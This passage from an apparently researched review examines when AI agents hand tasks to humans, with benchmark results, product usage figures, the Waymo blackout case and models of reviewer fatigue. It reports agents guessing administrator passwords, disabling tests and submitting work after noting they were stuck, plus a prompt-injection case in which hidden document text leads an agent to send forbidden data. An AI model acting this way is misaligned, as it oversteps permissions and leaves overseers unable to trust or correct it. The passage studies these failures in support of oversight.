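*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring deferral under shift in current language-model agents. Chen, Zhao and colleagues deliberately damaged the environments of 102 software repair tasks in twelve ways, much as Singh and colleagues had done with command-line tasks. Six of the faults were lasting barriers that only someone other than the agent could remove, such as a source folder the agent has no permission to change. The others blocked only the testing, cleared up after a retry, or left no bug to fix. Eight models attempted the tasks in a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

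The researchers also marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. In the locked-folder example, the agent reaches this step once its edit has been refused and it has either checked who owns the folder or failed to change the folder's permissions. This let the researchers distinguish an agent that gives up too early from one that carries on too long.

Faced with a lasting barrier, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs used up all 80 steps. The agents could have stopped honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified.

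Adding a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the extra calls to 17.5 and the share of runs that hit the limit to 6.7%. The agents found the evidence no sooner, but they acted on it more often. The share of runs with an unsafe step, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, also fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the runs without the tool, agents always took these steps after they had enough evidence to stop.

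Some models used the tool much more readily than others. The table covers only runs with a lasting barrier. GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether each hand-over note gave a person enough information to act. It wasn't told which model had written each note, but some of the notes were its own. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all these runs that ended in a hand-over with an adequate note.

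| Model | Runs handed to a human | Notes with enough information | Runs handed over with an adequate note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 92% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 69% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 76% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 53% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49% | 72% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 20% | 87% | 17% |

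The two Qwen models had low hand-over rates because they usually submitted their work as unverified, not because they kept working to the limit. This was honest, but it meant they didn't ask anyone to remove the barrier. The notes nearly always named the barrier and the help needed. Their most common weakness was leaving out part of what the agent had already done or checked, which the person taking over would have to work out again.

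The tool also caused a few needless requests. In ten runs, an agent handed over a task because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra did this in nine runs, about 4% of its runs with temporary faults, and its success rate on those tasks fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, though it handed over at real barriers just as often as GPT-5.6 Terra, so an agent can readily ask for help at real barriers without giving up on temporary faults.

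Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder 30B a simple program that watches for telltale sequences of errors and reminds the agent to consider what it can still do. They tried it on 102 tasks from a different collection, where handing over got the barrier removed. Hand-overs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs with a lasting barrier, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on undamaged tasks hardly changed. Because the program relies on error messages, it needs no confidence figure from the model, but it can't help with a shift that produces no errors, such as a changed rule on write-offs.

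### Asking about what is missing

An agent may also have to notice that it is missing information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each contained three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated human questions, but the human answers only those about the gaps. These are mostly clarifying questions rather than deferral.

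The table shows results for the database tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed. The number of questions per task is an estimate based on the other figures and assumes one useful question for each gap resolved.

| Model | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant | Questions per task | Success with nothing missing | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
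| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.6 | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.3 | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.2 | 90.7% | 39.3% |

Gemini asked about 50% more questions than Claude but resolved slightly fewer gaps. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps, and success rates were between 1% and 10%. Claude asked about five questions per programming task, but only 26% were relevant. Success rates were low partly because the researchers chose gaps that agents couldn't get past by guessing and required agents to resolve every one of them to pass.

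Agents didn't always ask a question when they recognized that something was missing. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models usually failed earlier, by acting on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing.

The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions, adding 0.3 to its reward for each relevant question and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus for covering more of the gaps. Without the bonus, asking a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. The skill also transferred to a kind of work not covered in training, as a version trained only on database tasks improved on programming, and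 vice versa.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent is 10% of the way through a long task, while clarifying the inputs stays useful until about halfway. An agent that waited until after the halfway point to ask did worse than one that never asked, so a count of questions per task can't show whether the questions helped. Neither of these studies measures a distribution shift.

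### Coding agents in everyday use

Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have published figures from real use. Anthropic's figures include one from a customer, the payroll company Gusto. A turn is the work an agent does from when it receives a user's message until it next stops.

| What happened | Rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| New users of Claude Code interrupted it | about 5% | turn |
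| Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it | about 9% | turn |
| Anthropic's own staff intervened in Claude Code's work, August 2025 | 5.4 times | session |
| The same, December 2025 | 3.3 times | session |
| An automatic check blocked Claude Code at Gusto at least once | about 10% | session |
| Cursor's agent interrupted the user at least once in its auto-review mode | about 7% | chat |

Strictly, none of these is a deferral rate. Anthropic's study of agent use doesn't give the share of turns in which Claude Code asks a question. It reports, from 500,000 sessions, that the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can partly recognize hard tasks. But a complex task may be familiar, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop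 at the wrong moments.

Anthropic's staff intervened less while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better model could explain both changes, but so could a better product or users who had learned to give clearer instructions. These figures can't show whether the agent needed less help because it had learned from earlier answers, as the theory of online learning predicts.

People also seem to check complex work less closely. Anthropic sees only individual tool calls from the agents that customers build on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. If the same pattern holds within a single product, the agent's own requests for human input matter most on complex tasks, because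 people supervise those least.

Deferral rates depend on settings as much as on the agent's judgement. Anthropic reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts switched off. In August 2026 the company changed the default on most individual and team plans so that an automatic check reviews actions instead of the user. Such a change can make an agent interrupt less without making it any better at judging when it needs help.

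Comparing rates with different denominators can make a change look larger or smaller than it is. Cursor compares its figure of 7% of chats with the roughly 40% of actions that were previously blocked for some business customers. If blocks were independent, a chat with ten actions and a 40% block rate would have at least one block 99% of the time. But many blocks never reach the user, because the agent finds a narrower way to do the job. So the two figures don't show how often those customers were interrupted before or how much that has changed. None of the published figures from these products separates familiar from unfamiliar work, so they don't measure how deferral changes under distribution shift.

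### Driverless taxis in a blackout

The clearest public case of distribution shift increasing requests for help involves Waymo's driverless taxis, which can ask a remote assistant about a confusing scene and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

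Waymo (2026) described the outcome in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, so the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service just before 6 p.m.

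Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. That is about 1.9 stops per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, and that an assistant's help may not always have been necessary. It keeps its routine figures on such stops confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the rate rose above normal.

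Each request was reasonable on its own, since a car should be careful when it has low confidence about a dark junction. But a single event lowered the confidence of many cars at once. A staff large enough for independent requests can be too small when requests arrive together, and every minute of waiting then increases the harm from deferring. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which works much like the insurer's alarm on recent claims. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

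Normal request rates are harder to find. In a separate post about remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reported that as of February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drive more than four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, but this staffing level puts only a loose upper limit on the number of requests. If each request took 30 seconds and the assistants were never idle, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles driven, though the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

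In February 2026 US Senator Ed Markey asked seven operators, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for details about their remote helpers, according to his office's report on the replies. The Verge reports that Waymo declined to disclose its number of help requests per mile, calling it "not material", although it said that it keeps detailed records. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". If operators published requests per mile for each city and month, outsiders could check whether the cars request more help when they enter a new city or encounter their first snow.

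## What frequent requests do to the people who answer them

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's assistants had so many requests that they answered late. People who get requests all day can also fail by answering at once without looking. The best data on this come from coding agents, many of which ask the user for approval before running a command. A fixed rule usually triggers these prompts, rather than the agent's own doubt, but the user, like any reviewer, has to check the proposed action and stop it if it is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the usual result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

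Reviewers who answer frequent requests may be tired, expect every request to be harmless, trust the agent too much, lack the context to judge, or have lost the skill to do so. These are separate problems, and asking less often helps with some but makes others worse.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The catch rates of 17% and 5% given at the start come from the largest test so far. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of the automated check it wanted to use instead of prompts.

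| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the check would still have let 11% through. Having a person review those 116 commands after the check would have helped very little, since the testers stopped only 6 of them (5%). The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked, so people and the check may tend to miss the same things, although six cases are too few to be sure.

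Anthropic published the comparison when it announced that the check would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the testers' 13.6% doesn't depend on how good the check is.

How often people catch dangerous commands may depend on the setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and a developer with a live database might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

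Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

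### Fatigue over a session

Testers blocked 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and don't show whether any individual became less careful. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

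Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, rest breaks would have prevented only about 4% of the 910 misses. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early group, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, a difference of 36.

Research on doctors gives a better idea of what wears people down. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them drug alerts and reminders. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinician became 30% less likely to accept one. Clinicians also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their workload made no difference, and their response to a newly introduced reminder didn't decline over time. These findings are also correlations, but they suggest that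 in that clinic, many requests at once and repeated requests did more harm than a heavy workload.

Attention also fades when there is too little to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) uses laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Someone monitoring an agent that rarely asks for anything is in the same position.

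Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about 48% of command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run practically any code.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and people's files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval does no harm, but these suggest that frequent requests can lead to no review at all, an outcome that catch rates don't measure.

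A product that learns from its users' answers can make this worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permissions. They warn that someone who keeps approving the same kind of request may be tired of being asked, so the product shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference.

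### Expecting every request to be harmless

The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so time spent answering prompts doesn't explain most of their misses. The most likely explanation is that people expect a permission prompt to be harmless because nearly all of them are.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful reviewers might approve as many, since if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Skimming may even be sensible, because at 15 seconds per prompt, finding that one command would take more than four hours of careful reading. But users decide how carefully to read without knowing how rare dangerous commands are or how much harm one would do.

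Hospitals have had this problem for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings from their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a clinician who has learned that most alerts don't matter may also dismiss an important one.

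People seem to adjust closely to the rate of false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Anyone who treated permission prompts this way would rarely examine one.

People miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, gave volunteers a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, so the volunteers missed more targets even though the targets were no harder to see.

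The share of errors in the reviewer's queue depends on the agent's threshold and the kind of shift. The insurer's figures show how much it can vary.

| Situation | Claims sent to the reviewer | Share of those proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims, 90% threshold | 50 | 40% |
| Ordinary claims, 97% threshold | 200 | 14% |
| Ordinary claims on the new form, 90% threshold | 1,000 | 3.6% |
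| Flood claims, 90% threshold | 400 | 50% |
| Flood claims, 97% threshold | 700 | 37% |

After the flood, the reviewer has far more claims to read, but errors are common enough to give them good reason to look carefully. The new claim form is more likely to make the reviewer careless, because someone who approves correct proposals all day learns to disregard the agent's doubts. If floods come a month later, the reviewer may still be approving out of habit. A cautious threshold has a milder version of the same effect, because the agent is more likely to be right about the claims it adds to the queue than about those already there.

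### Trusting the agent's judgement

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still accept too much of what the agent proposes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent keep the important decisions for themselves. It summarises *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with an experiment.

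Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and then recommend whether to extend or end the programme. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly.

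On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

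The effect on that recommendation was less direct. When the coin flip changed which recommendation the agent favoured, the share of participants who made it rose by 17 points, a difference that chance could explain. But the four earlier choices fed into the result, and the agent's preferences on those alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A person can therefore make the final decision without much influence over it.

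Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here and may have been a reasonable policy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), notes as a weakness that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, a flexible analysis is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

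Turner (2026), a biologist who reads such studies, worries in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while resting on choices its author barely considered. Deferral is supposed to bring independent judgement to those choices. If the agent states its own preference when it hands over a decision, the human may approve that preference without judging the choice independently.

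Skill doesn't reliably protect people. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software, though six is a small group and the result is specific to one tool. Experts may still be more willing to slow down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals worked on the same data-science assessment with an agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work.

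A reviewer who trusts the agent too much can also spoil the data an insurer uses to correct it. Of the 400 flood claims that the agent hands over at 60% confidence, 200 of its proposals are correct. If the reviewer approves 60 of the 200 wrong ones, the insurer's records will show 260 correct proposals out of 400, or 65%. The agent will then look slightly underconfident when it is overconfident, and recalibrating it from these records would raise its confidence.

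### Taking over without the context

The agent has usually been working for some time before it asks for permission, and the reviewer hasn't followed every step, so some dangerous actions are impossible to recognise from the request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

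Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen. The first showed only a short description of the action, and the others added information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
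| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Context more than halved the number of unsafe approvals, but reviewers also refused a few more safe requests and took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Linking the steps to their result may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Neither version worked especially well when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version.

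These volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests with the barest screen, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ in too many ways to say exactly why. But half of the requests were unsafe, people had only 12 to answer, and reviewing was their whole job, so rarity, fatigue and distraction had little chance to affect the results. The 24% they still missed with the best screen is therefore probably close to the lowest miss rate a design of this kind can achieve at present.

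Most products give the reviewer much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common approval prompt is a raw command on a single line, which is also the least informative kind. In 31 of the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users saw a command but not what it would do to their files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

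Longer tasks make context harder to recover. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe findings from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents. The developers grew so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems. To save effort, they assumed that the agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Under distribution shift, both assumptions are most likely to fail when someone needs them. The research institute Data & Society (2026), which did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, found that keeping control requires setting limits beforehand, watching the agent work, and reconstructing afterwards what it did, and that none of these is enough.

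The agent could supply the missing context when it hands back control, but the hand-over notes that Chen and colleagues examined often left out part of it.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge's paper gave its name to a problem that arises when a designer automates the routine work and leaves people the cases that the machine can't handle. Those are the hardest cases, and people have less practice for them because the routine work was how they learned and kept up their skill. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared for its failures, regardless of how many requests they get in a day.

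The clearest figures come from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors at Polish clinics performed unaided, before and after the clinics introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also measures how well doctors do the work themselves, which may decline at a different rate from their ability to check a machine's proposal.

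At the insurer, an adjuster who once settled every kind of claim now sees only the 50 the agent is unsure about. After a few years, the adjuster may have lost their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, and new adjusters never develop one. When the flood comes, the agent sends them 400 claims a day that nobody in the office has much experience with.

Asking people less often reduces their fatigue and their expectation that every request is harmless, but they lose more context and skill because they follow and do less of the work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, more escalation can make an agent less safe, but its model of fatigue doesn't establish what happens to a reviewer who has hardly anything to do for a year.

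### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems come from the way companies build and use agents. Developers judge an agent by its speed and the tasks it completes, and leave supervision to the user. The user then has to do their own work through the agent while also checking more steps than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people in that position fall back on quick judgements, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent, and get less practice at the work itself.

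They also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will examine those even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as evidence that an action was right.

There is good evidence that people approve too much and some evidence that they lose skill, but the loop is still a hypothesis. The evidence for mental decline includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that a reviewer catches fewer errors after a year of supervising agents. To find out, a study would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly with known errors.

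Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This point is less convincing, because an improving agent also makes fewer mistakes for its user to catch, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

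The more serious objection is that review fails because the requests are bad, and that people review well when requests are few and informative. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of their proposals are for better tools. But they point out that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reviewer to the agent's view, and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session or gives users expertise they lack.

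Claude Code's users provide some support for the objection. They reject only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, so they can clearly pay attention. However, plans arrive less often than permission prompts, describe the work in plain words, and come when changes are still easy to make. Users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, and a preference is easier to notice than a danger. The gap in rejection rates therefore doesn't show how much frequency matters.

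*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of frequent requests. People with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to decide on all 18 actions. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the participants to decide.

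| | Asked about every action | Asked about ten |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Time spent per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |

People who got fewer prompts spent 50% longer on each one but blocked no more of the actions that went too far. The prompts contained the same information in both groups, so the extra time may not have revealed anything new. People may also have approved some actions because they wanted them. More than 80% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few would consider dangerous. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short for fatigue to set in, so the experiment can't show how much reducing the number of prompts would help someone who answers them all day.

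Together with the results from Hossain and colleagues, this suggests that giving alert reviewers better information helps more than sending them fewer requests. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because more informative requests take longer to read. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer would need 27 minutes to handle 100 requests a day with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest screen. A user who already finds the shorter prompts tiresome is unlikely to spend twice as long on each request unless the agent asks about half as often.

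## The deferral rate beyond which more review means less safety

The insurer's calculations so far are based on a reviewer who catches every error, however many claims arrive. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that, and they caught a smaller share of errors late in a session than early on. If more requests make a reviewer less accurate, an agent that defers more often gets worse reviews, including reviews of the claims it was right to defer.

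Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm prompts an operator to take a closer look. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold based on its own detection and false-alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this doesn't give the best combined performance of alarm and operator, and that setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload could improve it a lot.

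### A reviewer who tires

Suppose the insurer has one reviewer, who catches 95% of wrong proposals on days with up to 300 requests. Each further 100 requests lowers the average catch rate for the whole day by 10 percentage points. These figures are invented. For simplicity, the reviewer never rejects a correct proposal, and the agent sends the claims most likely to be wrong first. A review still costs 1 unit and an error 10. The table shows a day of 1,000 flood claims, of which the agent would get 269 wrong.

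| Claims reviewed | Catch rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors nobody reviews | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 269 | 269 | 2,690 |
| 300 | 95% | 7.5 | 119 | about 127 | 1,565 |
| 400 | 85% | 30 | 69 | 99 | 1,390 |
| 700 | 55% | 117 | 9 | 126 | 1,960 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 202 | 0 | about 202 | 3,018 |

The safest deferral rate is 40%. Recalibrating the agent raised the rate from 40% to 70%. With a perfect reviewer, this saved the insurer 300 units a day, but with this reviewer it lets through 27 more errors and costs an extra 570. The agent's confidence figures are now accurate, but the 90% threshold is based on a perfect reviewer.

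Reviewing 700 requests a day protects customers no better than reviewing 300, although it more than doubles the reviewer's work. Reviewing everything is still safer than reviewing nothing, but 1,000 reviews prevent only 67 errors.

### The price of one more request

The cost rule can take this into account. Let r be the current catch rate, s the amount by which one more request lowers it, and E the number of errors already in the reviewer's queue. Sending one more claim, which the agent has a probability p of getting right, is worthwhile only if

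r × (1 − p) × c_w > c_l + s × E × c_w.

The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to prevent on the new claim. The right side is the cost of the review and the extra errors the reviewer will now miss among the claims already waiting.

At 400 flood claims, r is 85%, s is 0.1 points and E is 200. One more request makes the reviewer miss another 0.2 errors, which adds 2 units of loss and raises the request's total loss from 1 unit to 3. The request is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 35% likely to be wrong, so the threshold is about 65%. On an ordinary day with 50 requests, the threshold stays just under 90% because the reviewer is far from tired.

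The agent is wrong on 20% of the next group of flood claims. Even if reviews were free, sending one of these claims to the reviewer would do harm, because the reviewer would catch an average of 0.17 errors on it but miss 0.2 more on other claims.

### What moves the turning point

The result depends on how fast the catch rate falls. If it fell by 5 points per 100 requests instead of 10, the safest rate would be 70%, with 74 errors let through. The cheapest rate would still be 40%, because going from 40% to 70% would add 300 reviews and prevent only 15 errors. The safest rate rises above 40% when the catch rate falls by less than about 8.6 points per 100 requests.

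If a second reviewer takes half the claims, neither reviewer starts to tire until the agent sends 600, and each request beyond that does half as much damage. The safest deferral rate returns to 70%, and the number of errors let through falls to 35.

The agent's ability to rank claims matters too. If the same 269 errors were spread evenly over all the claims, the reviewer would catch the most by taking 625 claims, and 164 errors would still get through. Sending this reviewer more than 625 would let more errors through under any ranking that puts the likeliest errors first, because past that point the catch rate falls faster than the queue grows and the added claims are no more likely to be wrong than the earlier ones.

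The least obvious assumption is that extra requests make all of the day's reviews worse. That fits a reviewer who sees a large pile in the morning and hurries from the start. If attention only faded as the day went on, the reviewer could take the most doubtful claims first, and extra claims reviewed last would not affect the others. More deferral would then take more of the reviewer's time but never reduce safety. An insurer can sort claims this way, but a coding agent usually needs an answer before its next step, so its harmless requests often reach the reviewer before the dangerous one.

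### A simulation with coding agents' actions

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* applies a model like this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system escalated every action at or above a threshold.

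In the simulation, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests came before it:

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and reaches the floor of 20% at the 65th.

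| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even at the best deferral rates, the reviewer gets 80 to 90 requests, far more than they can handle well. But a tired reviewer in this model still catches one dangerous action in five, and none would be caught without review. The safest policy therefore overloads the reviewer, though less than full escalation does.

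Before adding fatigue, Turan looked for the threshold with the lowest total penalty, counting 50 points for letting through an action that should be blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless request. The best threshold escalated almost everything, because the risk scores couldn't separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Fatigue makes that policy worse, and the scores are still no better at separating actions, so many dangerous actions get through at every threshold.

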